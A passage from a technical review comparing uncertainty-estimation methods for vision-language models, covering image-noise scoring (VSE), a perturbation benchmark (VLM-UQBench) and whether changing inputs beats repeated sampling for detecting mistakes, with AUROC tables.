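VSE keeps the noise small and at a fixed level for two reasons. First, the score should describe uncertainty about the original image, and strong noise creates a different image for which another answer may be reasonable. Second, the method counts all ten answers equally, so mixing noise levels would give a badly distorted copy as much weight as a slightly distorted one. VL-Uncertainty, an earlier method, increases the blur from copy to copy and also rephrases the question. In the experiments with VSE, a noise level of 20 worked slightly better than higher levels, but it was the lowest tested, so the best level may be lower.

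VSE detected mistakes better than the other scores on all five benchmarks. On ViLP, a set of deliberately misleading images, its AUROC with Qwen2.5-VL was 0.650, compared with 0.535 for semantic entropy. With Gemma 3, their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.665 and 0.660.

A more informative experiment adds noise to the images but keeps the scoring method the same. It apparently uses ten answers per question both with and without noise. The table shows the AUROC on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge.

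| Model | Semantic entropy, original image | Semantic entropy, noisy images | VSE scoring, original image | VSE scoring, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.711 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.762 | 0.798 |

The noise helps in every row, by 0.033 to 0.072, and asking more often can't explain the gains if the number of answers is the same. The gains may be overstated, though, because the paper compared noise types and strengths on this same dataset. Its baselines also aren't fully consistent. Another score, SNNE, has an AUROC of 0.700 with Qwen2.5-VL in this experiment but 0.744 in the main comparison. Noise raised it to 0.720, which is still below the main comparison's figure without noise.

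Ta and colleagues' explanation that the noise works by revealing visual ambiguity is less clearly supported. Adding noise only to the objects mentioned in the question or answer gave an AUROC of 0.791, and adding it everywhere except on those objects still gave 0.752. The same scoring method reached 0.711 with Qwen2.5-VL without noise, so just over half of the gain remained when those objects were untouched.

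### Do the scores rise when the input gets worse?

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests uncertainty scores by deliberately damaging an image or a question and checking whether the score rises. The image edits include blur, noise and blacked-out pixels. The text edits include typos, missing words and rewrites that make the question subjective or unclear. The cross-modal edits disturb the match between image and question, for example by hiding the object the question is about.

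For each input, the model gives ten answers to the clean version and ten to the damaged one. The researchers use three scores that measure agreement among the answers. They compute how often each score is higher for the damaged version, then average the three rates. Ties count as no rise, so the rate can be below 50% even if the damage has no effect. For example, if a score rises for 45 of 100 inputs, falls for 45 and stays the same for ten, the rate is 45%. The correct reference is therefore the rate for a second set of answers to the same clean inputs, which includes the same ties and random variation.

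A setting is one combination of model, dataset and type of edit. The table counts the settings in which the score rose clearly more often than it did for a matched repeat of ten answers. The table gives ranges because either of the two clean sets can serve as the baseline.

| Type of edit | Settings above the repeat | Above it with either clean set as the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 112 of 168 | 95 |
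| Text | 61 to 62 of 120 | 51 |
| Cross-modal | 10 to 14 of 40 | 7 |

So in a third of the image settings and about half of the text settings, damaging the input had no clear effect beyond that of asking the question again. This doesn't necessarily mean the scores are flawed, because nobody measured how many of the edits made the question harder. GPT-4o wrote many of the cross-modal edits, and no person checked them. When Wang and colleagues edited questions about computer-drawn shapes so that several objects definitely fitted the description, the rate rose 28 percentage points more than it did for a harmless edit.

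Harmless edits, such as a light crop or a paraphrase, left the rate within 2 percentage points of the repeat. Paraphrases may still be useful, because the most common answer may differ between versions of a question even if each version produces equally varied answers. Inv-Entropy is designed to detect such differences.

The benchmark also tests whether a rise in the score reveals a new mistake. On the drawn shapes, the change in the score identified answers that had turned from right to wrong with a median AUROC of 0.60, while the score of the damaged input alone reached 0.69. A user would therefore have done better to use only the damaged input's score.

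### Changing the input or asking again

Wang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether changing the input works better than repeating it. They gave VL-Uncertainty five pairs of a blurred image and a rephrased question, and compared it with five answers to the unchanged input. Both methods used the same decoding settings and the same model to judge the answers' meaning. The table gives the AUROC for telling clean inputs from three kinds of uncertain ones, with the changed input first and the repeated input second.

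| Model | Poor image | Unclear or subjective question | Image doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.64 / 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

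The 15 comparisons show no sign that changing the image and the question together helps. Repeating the unchanged input did better in 13 of them, though most of the gaps were small, and LLaVA's gaps mostly disappeared with longer answers.

This test and the noise experiment by Ta and colleagues both separate the effect of changing the input from that of asking the model more often, with opposite results. Wang and colleagues tested whether a score identifies uncertain inputs, which the model may still answer correctly, while Ta and colleagues tested whether it detects wrong answers. Another difference is that VL-Uncertainty rephrases the question and VSE doesn't. Ta and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. On A-OKVQA, VSE beat semantic entropy on all five models, while VL-Uncertainty beat it on only two.

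The main results for Inv-Entropy don't settle whether rewording a text-only prompt reveals mistakes better than repeating it. The missing experiment is to ask each question five times in each of ten wordings, ask it fifty times in its original wording, and compare how well the two sets of answers reveal mistakes.

These comparisons also don't include ensembles of separately trained language models. Repeated sampling is not a substitute for such an ensemble, because all the answers come from the same weights.
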